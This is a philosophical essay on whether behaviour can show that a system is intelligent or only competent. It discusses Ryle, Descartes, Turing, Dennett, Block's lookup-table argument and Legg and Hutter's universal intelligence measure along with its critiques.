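# Can behaviour show that a system is intelligent, or only that it is competent?

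## What separates competence from intelligence

Competence is reliable success at a task or set of tasks, however that success comes about. People, animals, simple organisms and machines all have it. Intelligence, if it is anything more than competence, is a property that underlies some competence but not all of it. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether behaviour can show that a system has this property, or only that the system succeeds.

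In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle illustrated the gap between competence and intelligence with a clock and a circus seal. An accurate clock keeps good time and a well-drilled seal performs its tricks without a mistake, yet people call only the clockmaker and the trainer intelligent. Ryle wrote that to be intelligent is "not merely to satisfy criteria, but to apply them". The clock meets the standard for timekeeping without trying to. An intelligent performer watches for slips, corrects them and builds on what worked last time, so earlier performances change later ones, whereas in mere habit each performance copies the one before. Ryle's example is a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark in a high wind. Unlike someone strolling along a pavement, the mountaineer tests each foothold and is unlikely to make the same mistake twice.

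Ryle also separated skill from luck. One bull's eye doesn't show whether a soldier is a marksman. An observer also has to consider his other shots, whether he can still hit the target when the wind or range changes, and the advice he gives the soldier next to him. A soldier who was merely lucky lacks even competence, whereas the seal is competent and the doubt is about what explains its competence. All this evidence is still behaviour, actual or possible. Ryle denied that an intelligent act needs a separate act of thinking before it. People can also think stupidly, he argued, so that thinking would need earlier thinking to make it intelligent, and the series would never end.

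### Descartes's two tests

René Descartes had used a clock as an example three centuries earlier. In part 5 of the *Discourse on Method* (1637), he proposed two tests for telling a machine in human shape from a real human being, one of speech and one of action. *Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)* gives both passages in Massey's translation.

Descartes allowed that a machine could utter words, even fitting ones. It might ask what you want when touched in one place, for example, or cry out that you are hurting it when touched in another. But he could not conceive of a machine that arranged words in enough different ways to respond to the meaning of whatever anyone said in its presence, which he thought even the dullest people can do.

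The action test concerns the range of things a machine can do. Descartes accepted that a machine might do several things as well as any person, or better, but he was sure that it would fail at others, and that these failures would show it did not act from understanding. He called reason "a universal instrument", useful in every situation, whereas a bodily organ needs a particular arrangement for each action. He thought a machine with enough arrangements for all the situations of life was "morally impossible", which then meant impossible in practice.

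Descartes then applied the same argument to animals. Some animals outdo people at particular tasks but show no sign of intelligence at others. He reasoned that if their superior performance came from a mind, they would have more mind than any of us and would do better at everything. Since they do not, something else must explain their skill, just as wheels and springs explain why a clock measures time more exactly than a person can.

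So an animal's failure at other tasks changes the explanation of its success. If reason had produced the good performance, it would also have been available for the other tasks. It evidently was not, so the good performance came from some special-purpose mechanism. The inference is valid if reason is universal and mechanisms are special-purpose, but both assumptions are doubtful. People who plainly reason can be hopeless outside their own field, though perhaps never as completely as Descartes's animals. A single computer runs many different programs on the same parts, so a system can act in varied ways without a matching variety of organs.

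In his speech test, Descartes treated flexible speech as proof of reason because he saw no other way to produce it. Until recently, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) observes, machines generally could not hold conversations varied enough to make the comparison with people pressing. Large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can hold such conversations. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) points out that they appear to do what Descartes had called "not conceivable". According to *Language and Thought* (2025), they also regularly make reasonably good inferences across many of the domains that people reason about, which no other kind of AI system does. Either these systems reason, or flexible speech can come from something that does not reason.

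### Two words with more than one meaning

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block uses "intelligence" to mean something like "the possession of thought or reason". He sets aside a common meaning of the word, being cleverer than other people. The dispute about clocks, seals and machines concerns intelligence in Block's sense.

The two meanings are easy to confuse because so much research on intelligence is about differences between people. *Intelligent Behaviour* (Coelho Mollo, 2022) describes the dominant approach in psychology as devising tests and then trying to explain why some people score higher than others. The test writers can assume that everyone taking the test is able to think, so they don't need to guard against ways of scoring high without thinking, which people are unlikely to have. A machine that outscores most people has therefore shown competence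 on the test items, but whether it thinks is still an open question.

Whether a system is intelligent at all may be a matter of degree. Coelho Mollo describes a liberal view on which most organisms and artificial systems are intelligent, though nearly all of them only slightly. He also describes a conservative view, which sets a vague threshold and excludes systems whose behaviour is too narrow or too rigid. He prefers the conservative view because a scientific notion of intelligence has to pick out something distinctive.

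Linguists use "competence" to mean almost the opposite of reliable success. Noam Chomsky, in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), defined competence as a speaker's knowledge of the language and performance as the actual use of it. The two differ because speakers make false starts, change what they plan to say and run out of memory. A sentence with one relative clause inside another, for example, can be grammatical and still confuse most listeners. In Chomsky's terms, the listeners have the competence but their performance falls short. James Higginbotham, in *Noam Chomsky's Linguistic Theory* (1982), called the term unfortunate, since it suggests a skill and Chomsky meant a state of knowledge. A linguist who credits a system with competence is therefore making a claim about what lies behind its behaviour, while an engineer usually means only that the system does its job.

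### What intelligence is and what gives it away

Chomsky held that observed speech may provide evidence of a speaker's knowledge without being what linguists study. The same distinction applies to intelligence. A constitutive claim is that intelligence consists in behaving, or being able to behave, in certain ways. If that is true, no later discovery could show that a system with the right behaviour was not intelligent, just as none could show that a closed figure with three straight sides was not a triangle. An evidential claim is that behaviour is a sign of intelligence, which other facts can strengthen or cancel, as when a blood test rules out measles in someone with a rash.

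The constitutive claim is that behaving in the right way is both necessary and sufficient for intelligence. Many people want to claim something weaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* distinguishes several strengths of claim about a behavioural test. Passing might be logically necessary and sufficient for intelligence, or logically sufficient but not necessary. It might be a criterion, which justifies calling the system intelligent unless some further fact overturns that verdict. Or it might only make intelligence more probable, by an amount that grows with the length and difficulty of the test. The last two are evidential claims. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Alan Turing, whose conversational test is the usual example, thought passing was sufficient but not necessary, so he did not offer it as a definition.

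People arguing about behaviour often mistake which of these claims they are refuting. An intelligent creature that never speaks is a counterexample to the claim that conversation is necessary for intelligence, but not to the claim that it is sufficient. A counterexample to the second claim would be something that converses well but has no intelligence.

The clearest trouble for necessity is a person who is completely paralysed and thinking perfectly well. Such a person does nothing, and would do nothing whatever anyone said to them. Block deals with the case by separating dispositions from capacities. A disposition is what a system would do given an input, and to a first approximation a list of conditionals specifies it:

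- if input *i* occurs, the system emits output *o*.

Glass is brittle in this sense: strike it and it shatters, and it is brittle even if nobody ever strikes it. A capacity is what the system could do if its internal conditions were right, so each conditional gains a clause about an internal state *s*:

- if internal state *s* holds and input *i* occurs, the system emits output *o*.

In a human being, *s* includes suitable beliefs and desires, working muscles and senses, and the absence of a paralysing drug such as curare. In a machine, *s* may require only an intact fuse. A paralysed person has lost the disposition to answer questions sensibly but kept the capacity. The same is true of someone who plays dumb because they think it benefits them.

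Defining intelligence by capacities rather than dispositions saves the constitutive claim from the counterexample of the paralysed person, but Block admits that his sketch leaves unclear which internal states the extra clause may include. This matters because even a paperweight could hold a conversation if its insides were rearranged enough. The definition therefore needs a limit that separates restoring a system's use of an ability from giving it a new one, and behaviour alone will not always reveal where that limit falls. The distinction between capacities and dispositions also weakens Descartes's action test. Floundering at a task shows that a system is not disposed to succeed at it, but only sometimes shows that it could not have succeeded. For example, an animal may ignore a puzzle because it is frightened or not hungry.

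### A thermostat, a chess program and a crow

A simple thermostat is the first of three example systems that each reach a goal. It switches the heating on when the room falls below a set temperature and off when the room is warm enough.

In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue became the first computer to beat a reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match under standard tournament controls (IBM, *Deep Blue*). Richard Korf's *Does Deep-Blue use AI?* (1997) explains that it took its opening moves from a rote table. After that it searched ahead through possible moves and replies, at about 200 million positions a second, scored positions with a formula, and picked the move with the best outcome, assuming the opponent would also play well. IBM said on its web pages that this was not artificial intelligence, apparently, Korf thought, because the company equated the term with simulating human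 thought.

In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), the computer scientist Drew McDermott also called the program unintelligent, but for a reason like Descartes's. Deep Blue could win a game but could not recognise a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. McDermott rejected the complaint that it only searched blindly, because a brain must also work through small operations that are not intelligent on their own. He ultimately concluded that Deep Blue was a "little bit" intelligent.

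The crow example comes from *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows* (von Bayern, Danel and colleagues, 2018). The researchers showed eight wild-caught birds some food in a box, and the birds pushed it out with a long stick. The researchers then left only short pieces, some hollow and some solid, none of which could reach the food. Four birds fitted two pieces together and used the longer tool, each within six minutes of handling the parts. The other four kept poking with the short pieces.

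All three systems are competent. Evidence about goals would show whether their behaviour depends on a goal or merely ends in a useful result. Turning the thermostat's dial changes the temperature to which it heats the room, so a setting does control its behaviour, but all it can do is flick one switch. Deep Blue had many routes to a win and adjusted its moves to its opponent's replies. To test whether the crows simply found joining sticks rewarding in itself, the researchers placed food sometimes within reach of a single piece and sometimes beyond it. The birds used a joined tool first in 79 per cent of trials when they needed one and in 29 per cent when they did not. One would expect that pattern if the birds joined sticks to get the food, though only four birds took part and the difference was statistically significant for only two of them.

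Adaptation is change in a system's behaviour as a result of its own past interactions with the world, and it is evidence that neither a designer nor evolution fixed the whole performance in advance. The thermostat behaves the same way on its thousandth night as on its first. Korf's account of Deep Blue includes no part that the program revised based on its own games. One crow, Mango, later faced food that even a two-piece tool could not reach. It took him seven attempts at joining pieces to make a three-piece tool firm enough to use, and he went on to build some with four pieces. His behaviour is closer to that of Ryle's mountaineer than to that of his seal.

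Novelty counts against replay, in which a system repeats an answer that someone stored in it or drilled into it. When we call something novel, we always need to specify who or what it is new to. Deep Blue could meet a position that had never arisen in any chess game, and it would apply the same procedure as before. The crows' joined tool was new to those birds, and nobody had found wild crows making one, but their species has an inherited tendency to probe holes with sticks. Von Bayern and colleagues argue that accident and gradual reward do not explain the behaviour well, but write that the underlying cognitive processes "remain opaque".

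How much that opacity matters depends on what intelligence is, and there are four main positions. The first is that intelligence is just the right behaviour, or the capacity for it, whatever goes on inside the system. The second, Block's psychologism, is that intelligence depends on the internal processing. Two systems could then behave identically and only one be intelligent, for instance because the other just looked up its replies in a stored list. The third, which falls between these, treats behaviour as strong evidence, enough to justify calling a system intelligent until something about its workings or failures shows otherwise. The fourth and most demanding is that intelligence requires understanding, or aims that are the system's own, however successful its behaviour is.

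## The view that the right behaviour is enough

People judge one another's intelligence by what they say and do, without examining their brains. Someone who holds that the right behaviour is enough for intelligence can ask why an animal or a machine should have to meet a different standard.

### Turing's replacement question

Alan Turing made this argument about machines in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He began with the question "Can machines think?" Answering it by studying how people use the words "machine" and "think" would amount to taking an opinion poll, which he thought absurd, so he replaced it with a question about a guessing game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and give typed answers to an interrogator, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong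 as often if a machine took the man's part.

Typed answers separate intellectual abilities from physical ones. Turing saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial skin, and he didn't want to penalise it for doing badly in beauty competitions, any more than he would penalise a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The interrogator can still raise almost any subject. In Turing's sample exchange, the witness declines to write a sonnet, solves a chess problem by finding the checkmate, and spends about 30 seconds on a sum before getting it wrong by 100. A machine would need to make such mistakes, because perfect arithmetic would give it away.

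Turing's imitation game partly tests resemblance to human beings. He admitted that a machine could lose because what it did, though it deserved to be called thinking, was very different from what people do. He called this objection "a very strong one", but said it need not trouble anyone if a machine did play the game well.

Turing gave more space to an objection from the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. He replied that, on the most extreme form of this view, the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same reasoning, nobody could be sure that anyone else thinks. People avoid the problem by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He then imagined an oral examination on the sonnet. The examiner suggests changing "a summer's day" to "a spring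 day", and the machine objects that the line would no longer scan. The machine agrees that "a winter's day" would scan but says that nobody wants to be compared to one. Examiners question students this way to find out whether they understand something or have learnt it "parrot fashion".

Turing's reply makes it harder to justify accepting such answers from a student but rejecting them from a machine. It doesn't quite rule this out, since we know that the student has a brain like ours and don't know that about the machine.

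Turing replaced a vague question with a clearer one, and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap worked out how to judge such a replacement. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, applies Carnap's four standards to definitions of intelligence. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one, exact, fruitful for science, and simple. Zoologists did this well when they replaced the everyday idea of a fish, which included whales and seals, with a narrower one. Defining intelligence as speed over 100 metres would be exact, but it would be a bad replacement because it has so little to do with what people meant by the word. Turing knew that people would disagree about whether his replacement was a good one, so he did not think he could abandon the original question altogether.

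### Ryle's open-ended dispositions

Gilbert Ryle thought that people used the ordinary concept of intelligence competently every day, so he did not want to replace it. He thought philosophers had misdescribed how people used it. In one of his examples, a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories, and then asks where the University is. But the University is just the way everything the visitor has seen is organised. Ryle thought philosophers make the same kind of mistake when they treat the mind as a further thing hidden behind what people do.

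A single action can mislead, as when a soldier hits the bull's eye by luck. A parrot may squawk "Socrates is mortal" just after someone has stated premises that imply it. A boy thinking about cricket may answer a multiplication problem by rote and give the same answer as a boy who works it out. For Ryle, the difference between the boys consists of facts about them that an observer could test, such as what each would do with an unfamiliar sum.

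These claims have no natural end. Many dispositions are more complex than the brittleness of glass and can show themselves in many ways. Ryle pointed out that Jane Austen could not convey the particular pride of her heroine in *Pride and Prejudice* by describing one typical reaction, and had to show her acting, speaking and feeling in many different situations. Intelligence also shows itself in many ways. A boy who has picked up chess by watching may be unable to state a single rule, but he shows that he knows how to play by making permitted moves, avoiding forbidden ones and protesting when his opponent cheats. A boy who can only recite the rules does not know how to play.

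On this account, intelligence can be observed in behaviour, but an observer can still be wrong about it. Someone who thinks a boy can calculate when he has only memorised the answers is wrong about how he would answer unfamiliar sums. Testing him on a few more will reveal the mistake, without any need to look inside him.

It is still difficult to say what an intelligent person would do, because every such prediction depends on what the person wants and believes. A good chess player will avoid losing her queen, unless she wants to let a child win or hasn't noticed the threat. Wants and beliefs are also mental states, so it seems impossible to complete a list of intelligent behaviour without mentioning mental states.

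### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett, a student of Ryle's who later defended him in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, accepted that beliefs and wants have to be attributed together. He proposed to test them jointly by how well they predict what a system will do. In essays collected in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he described three ways to make such predictions. The first uses the system's physical make-up and the laws of physics, and the second uses what its designer (or evolution) built it to do. The third, the intentional stance, treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

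Chess computers show why it is useful to predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and goals. Nobody could predict Deep Blue's next move by tracing currents through its chips. But an ordinary player who assumed that it wanted to win and that it knew where the pieces stood could safely predict that it would take an undefended queen. Dennett held that if this method reliably predicts much of a system's behaviour, the system really does have beliefs and goals, and there is no further fact to discover about whether it has them.

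This view may seem to imply that everything has beliefs. One could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett replied that this description doesn't help people predict anything they couldn't already predict from knowing that it is a lectern. He did count a thermostat as a minimal case of a believer, and treated the difference between it and a person as a matter of degree.

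Critics have suspected that such beliefs are only a convenient fiction. Dennett replied with a story about Martians who can predict everything on Earth from the motions of particles. A human overhears a woman on the telephone asking her husband to pick up wine on his way home with his boss, and predicts that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle. The Martians need a gigantic calculation to predict the same thing, and the human's success would baffle them because they would be missing a pattern that is really there.

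This is a good argument that beliefs and goals are real patterns in behaviour, but it doesn't show that a system with those patterns is intelligent. The thermostat has a goal in Dennett's sense, and few people would say that it thinks. To show intelligence, we would also need an account of how varied and adaptable the behaviour has to be.

### An account for working scientists

Coelho Mollo tries to supply one that psychologists, zoologists and AI researchers could share. He sets five requirements for a useful concept of intelligence:

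- Species-neutrality: it doesn't favour one species in advance, as a test of language or logic favours humans.
- Origin-neutrality: it doesn't favour systems that evolved over systems that people designed, or the reverse.
- Multiple realisability: it leaves open that quite different mechanisms could produce intelligence.
- Epistemic distinctiveness: it does some scientific work that the concepts of cognition and rationality do not already do.
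- Responsiveness to scientific practice: it refines the way scientists already use the word.

A purely behavioural account doesn't mention species, origin or mechanism, so it meets the requirements about all three. To meet the requirement about scientific practice, Coelho Mollo looks at what the many published definitions have in common and finds four recurring features. On this account, a system is intelligent if its behaviour is, often enough, general (appropriate in a variety of circumstances), flexible (changing appropriately when circumstances are new or uncertain), goal-directed (appropriate to goals the system plausibly has) and adaptive (changing appropriately in light of past dealings with the world). "Often enough" excludes the occasional lucky success. A program that recognises objects in all sorts of scenes but does nothing else lacks generality.

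Coelho Mollo rejects the liberal view, on which plants, fungi and bacteria would count as slightly intelligent, because it fails the requirement of distinctiveness. He points out that scientists already use the word "cognitive" for simple organisms that process information about their surroundings or actively maintain themselves, so calling them slightly intelligent adds almost nothing. A liberal could treat the higher degrees of intelligence as a special group, but that would amount to adopting the conservative's threshold. Bacteria could still count as intelligent on the conservative view if experiments showed that they had enough of the four features. Coelho Mollo thinks Deep Blue's moves were rational within chess, but he does not count it as intelligent at all, whereas McDermott had granted it a little intelligence.

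He treats the four features as symptoms, useful for sorting real systems and realistic future ones, and insists that his account is neither a definition nor a criterion. He doubts that most interesting concepts in sciences like psychology have strict definitions, and he thinks the phenomena here are too varied, and their boundaries too unclear, for one. The account can therefore still be useful if it fails in contrived cases, such as Block's imaginary machine that looks up every reply in a stored list. A permanently paralysed person shows none of the symptoms, so one has to rely on other grounds, such as the person's belonging to a kind that normally shows them.

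This modesty makes the account hard to refute, but also less convincing as an account of what intelligence is. If it can misclassify a lookup table, then intelligence must depend on something besides the four features. Coelho Mollo could reply that misclassifying the table only means classifying it in a way that is not useful to scientists. He would then need to explain why that classification is not useful, and the obvious explanation depends on how the table works.

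### Legg and Hutter's measure

The phrases "often enough" and "a variety of circumstances" leave a lot to judgement. In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to replace that judgement with an equation. They started from a verbal definition, in which intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one. With biased coins it may not be, and an agent that learns will change its guess after enough tosses. The measure is

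$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

and its symbols have the following meanings:

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward after any such history.
- $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
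- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, which lies between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$ on a chosen general-purpose computer, the reference machine.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment in the final score. Each extra bit of description halves it.
- $\Sigma$ means that one adds up the weighted rewards over all environments, and $\Upsilon$ (upsilon) is the total.

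There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Anyone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test will continue with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers but gives 58 next, which the examiner will mark wrong. An agent that expects simple patterns should do well on average if simple environments count for more.

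Averaging also separates good choices from lucky ones. In another of their examples, a questioner points to one ten-dollar note after another and hands it over whenever the player answers yes. After twelve rounds, the intelligent answer is clearly yes. Unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who answers yes in round thirteen. A less intelligent player who hasn't spotted the pattern may survive and so do better in this environment, but will do worse across the whole set.

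Deep Blue scores very low despite earning a high reward in chess, because chess is one environment with a small weight. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that records which actions have earned rewards after which observations. That program usually repeats the best action and acts at random 10 per cent of the time, and it can exploit some regularity in almost any environment. Slow learners also score lower because they miss rewards while they learn. François Chollet's later measure deals with learning more directly.

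Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly, because no program can work out $K$ for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that turning $\Upsilon$ into a practical test is not straightforward. Any real test can use only a finite sample of environments. Legg and Hutter compare this to testing a sequence of digits for randomness, since the sequence may pass every test anyone has tried and still contain a pattern. So even if intelligence consists entirely in behaviour, the behaviour anyone has observed is only evidence of it.

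### How the choice of language changes the ranking

The reference machine amounts to a language for writing descriptions, and a description that is short in one language may be longer in another. Suppose there are only three environments. A specialist scores 1 in the simplest and 0 in the other two, and a generalist scores 0.7 in all three.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Description lengths ($K$) | 2, 4, 6 | 3, 4, 5 |
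| Weights ($2^{-K}$) | 0.25, 0.0625, 0.0156 | 0.125, 0.0625, 0.0313 |
| Specialist's score | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Generalist's score | about 0.23 | about 0.153 |

The specialist wins in language A and the generalist wins in language B, though neither has changed its behaviour. The specialist wins whenever the simplest environment carries more than 70 per cent of the total weight, and that environment carries 76 per cent in A and 57 per cent in B.

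No description in the example changed by more than one bit. Any general-purpose language can translate programs from any other with a translator of fixed length, so the values of $K$ in two languages never differ by more than a constant. For many purposes, that constant matters little when the descriptions are long. In Legg and Hutter's sum, however, $K$ is an exponent, so a shift of ten bits can multiply a weight by about a thousand.

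Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of weights can affect the scores. Hutter thus co-authored both the measure and the most damaging criticism of it. The paper uses a slightly more general version of the measure, in which the weights need not be exact powers of two and later rewards count for less. In its simplest example, one first action leads to full reward for ever and the other to none. If this environment has 99.9 per cent of the weight, every agent that starts with the right action scores above 0.999 and every agent that starts with the wrong one scores below 0.001, whatever else they can do.

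Leike and Hutter then proved two general results. The first concerns AIXI, a theoretical agent that is impossible to build and that gets the highest possible score for a given choice of language. Under some other choice, it scores almost nothing while other agents score almost 1. The second is that for any behaviour a computer could carry out, including doing nothing, some choice of language puts its score as close to the top as one likes. That choice gives most of the weight to an environment that permanently punishes any departure from the behaviour. They concluded that AIXI is only "a relative theory of intelligence".

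Legg and Hutter had already conceded in 2007 that changing the machine could change the ranking. They suggested allowing only simple reference machines, and expected the choice among those to matter little for highly capable agents. This is plausible when one agent is far more capable than the other, and the machines constructed for the proofs are certainly peculiar. But nobody has found a principled way to say which machines are natural. One attempt favoured machines that other machines can easily imitate, but it failed because the calculation does not converge. Another requires a short translator to and from some trusted machine, but someone still has to choose that machine.

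A more practical reply is to choose test questions whose answers hardly depend on the language. In the C-Test, which José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague devised in the 1990s, people or programs complete sequences such as a, d, g, j. Each sequence has one continuation that is much simpler than any other, so it should be the simplest in any reasonable language. The test also uses a computable measure of complexity, which takes running time into account. Legg and Hutter object that it only tests prediction, and an agent in the world also has to act.

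Other critics question whether simplicity should set the weights at all. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments need more than 100 bits to describe, yet the ones that need 100 or fewer almost completely determine the score. It proposes a different way to compare agents.

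Without weights on environments, one agent would count as more intelligent than another only if it did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent ever beats another in this way across all computable environments, because wherever two agents would act differently, some environment rewards one choice for ever and gives nothing for the other. So "a wide range of environments" cannot mean all of them counted impartially. Someone has to decide which ones matter, whether by choosing a reference machine or, like Coelho Mollo, by judging what counts as appropriate behaviour in a variety of circumstances. Intelligence may still be a matter of behaviour, but behaviour alone will not settle which agent is more intelligent.

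### What the view gains and what it costs

The main attraction of these accounts is their impartiality, though Turing's game is less impartial than the others because the machine has to pass for a human being. Neither Coelho Mollo's four features nor Legg and Hutter's equation refers to brains, language or evolution. Legg and Hutter even suggest that people might not score very high compared with some learning programs, because so much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. This impartiality is useful for comparing crows, programs and people, but it also makes the measure somewhat less like the ordinary concept of intelligence, by Carnap's standard of similarity.

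The drawback of this view is that only further behaviour, such as Ryle's rote learner failing at a new sum, can overturn a judgement about whether a system is intelligent. If the behaviour is right across the whole relevant range, it makes no difference whether careful reasoning or something much cruder produced it. Legg and Hutter accept this. They treat understanding the same way. If it improves performance, their measure already counts it, and if it does not, it is of no practical concern to them. They answer Block's lookup table example by saying that "we simply do not care" how an agent gets its results, as long as it gets them.

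Leike and Hutter's mathematics shows that this reply commits them to calling a lookup table intelligent. In principle, a table could store AIXI's action after every possible history up to some large number of steps. Rewards after that point count for very little, so a long enough table can score as close to the maximum as anyone likes. The table would be impossibly large and would only look up the next entry, yet by the measure it would be more intelligent than almost anything else that could exist. An engineer who wants a machine that works may be content with that, but someone who uses the word "intelligence" in Block's sense will want to know what part of the table's operation is thinking.

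## The view that internal processing decides

Block holds that the table does not think, however well it behaves. He chose such a strange machine to argue for psychologism because he believed the usual objections to behaviourism had missed the most important claim.

### What the usual objections leave standing

Philosophers worked out those objections mainly for states such as pain and desire. Hilary Putnam imagined a community of people who feel pain but have no tendency to show it, so a disposition to wince and groan can't be necessary for pain. Perfect pretenders, who wince and groan but feel no pain, show that it isn't sufficient either. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach argued that what people do depends on all their wants and beliefs together, which is also a problem for Ryle's account. Different combinations can therefore lead to the same behaviour. Someone may groan from pain, or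 from a strong wish to seem in pain.

Only half of this carries over to intelligence. A clever person can play dumb, so a disposition to act intelligently isn't necessary for intelligence. But pretending perfectly to be intelligent, whatever the conversation, would seem to take intelligence. Block can't think of any combination of mental states that leaves intelligence out and still produces a thorough, reliable disposition to act intelligently. The usual objections therefore leave open the possibility that the right behaviour is sufficient for intelligence, which is all Turing had claimed.

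### A stronger behavioural definition

Block makes the behaviourist's position as strong as he can before he attacks it. If "intelligent" simply meant "passes Turing's test", it would make no sense to ask whether a machine had passed by luck. The definition would also depend on how easily people are fooled. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for keywords. It ranked "father" above "everybody", so anyone who typed that their father was afraid of everybody would get a question about their father. If it found no keyword, it could return to an earlier remark containing "my". His secretary wanted to talk to the program in private and asked him to leave the room. A more suspicious judge might make the opposite mistake and reject an intelligent machine for its machine-like style.

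So Block drops the judge. He supposes for the sake of argument that someone could define a sensible reply in purely behavioural terms, though he doubts it. He also requires a capacity instead of a disposition, so that people who are paralysed or playing dumb still qualify. He then defines conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including those that nobody happens to make, and this definition avoids all the usual objections.

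### The machine that stores every conversation

Two people who take turns to type for an hour can produce only a finite number of different conversations. Block imagines a vast team of programmers who list every one in which the second party's contributions are sensible. They might keep the replies consistent by writing what his Aunt Bertha would say. The machine then works as follows:

1. The interrogator types a sentence, A.
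2. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The interrogator answers with C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

A tidier version stores a branching tree, with one prepared reply to each thing the interrogator might say at each point.

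Either machine would reply sensibly to whatever anyone typed, so it has the capacity that the definition requires, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that exact point in the conversation. But Block accepts that if people design a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, it would have its own intelligence, just as a child does whose parents worked hard to educate it.

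Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, traces the basic idea of Block's paper to Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, who remarked in 1956 that a machine with a complete dictionary of responses would satisfy Turing's definition without thinking in the usual sense. Block developed the remark into a full argument and extended it beyond conversation. Suppose a creature had eyes like film cameras, which sent its brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Nobody would call it unintelligent for that reason. But there are only finitely many such pictures, so the creature could see only finitely many sequences of them in a given time. Programmers could in principle list these sequences too, and pair each one with a movement. The resulting robot would act just as a person would in every situation, but it would do so by looking up each movement.

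### Martians and grandmasters

Many philosophers reject psychologism because it sounds like prejudice. Michael Dummett wrote that if a Martian or a robot behaved as speakers of a language do, we could credit it with knowing the language as rightly as we credit a human, however different its mechanisms were. Block agrees about the Martians. He imagines that people trade with them, enjoy their films and publish their articles, and then discover that Martian minds work quite differently from ours. For example, one mind might reason directly in English sentences, while another first translated them into a logical notation. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to decide then that the Martians had never been intelligent.

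Psychologism doesn't imply that decision. It holds that at least one way of producing behaviour is not intelligent, but it allows any number of different ways to be intelligent.

Another objection is that Block has quietly changed the meaning of "intelligent" by adding a condition about what goes on inside. Block replies with a story about chess. Jones plays two of the world's best grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. He plays the first grandmaster's opening move against the second, plays the second's answer against the first, and continues this way to the end. The grandmasters are in effect playing each other, so Jones is certain to score one point out of two. An onlooker would think Jones a genius until they learned his method. They would then change their mind about him without changing what they meant by "intelligent".

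This is a good answer to the complaint about meaning, but the relay is not quite the same kind of case as the table, because Jones's moves reveal someone else's intelligence. Block insists that his machine is disqualified because its processing is too elementary, not because the intelligence belongs to its programmers. A table that formed by cosmic accident, with no programmers, would be just as unintelligent. It lacks the "richness" that intelligence requires. Block admits that he can't say much about what this richness is, but he suggests that it may have to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving. In his defence, he argues that we could see that a definition of life that counted paper clips as alive was wrong without knowing what life is. That is fair as a reply to a definition, but it doesn't help us judge any system less extreme than the table.

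### Whether the table really lacks intelligence

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the machine isn't intelligent, but in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) he argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its processing. If he is right, the example supports a form of behaviourism. He sides with Wittgenstein, who thought that internal processes could be chaotic as far as psychology is concerned.

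If the programmers have copied everything an intelligent person would do over some period, any fault in the machine's behaviour during that period would also be a fault in the person's. The machine has no information about events after its programmers finished, so it can't discuss this morning's news, but Block replies that a castaway who has missed 25 years of news is still intelligent. The machine also stops making sense when its stored conversations run out, but no person would live long enough to pass a 500-year test either. One might object that people do more with words than exchange sentences, since they ask for the salt and then use it, but Block can use his table to control a robot.

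The best candidate for a difference between the person and the machine is that the person could have continued for longer. Block grants that people may have an unlimited capacity for conversation in an idealised sense, like Chomsky's notion of competence. The machine has no such capacity. But to explain this idealisation, a behaviourist has to describe a person's language mechanisms and imagine them with unlimited memory and no interruptions, which already involves talking about internal processes.

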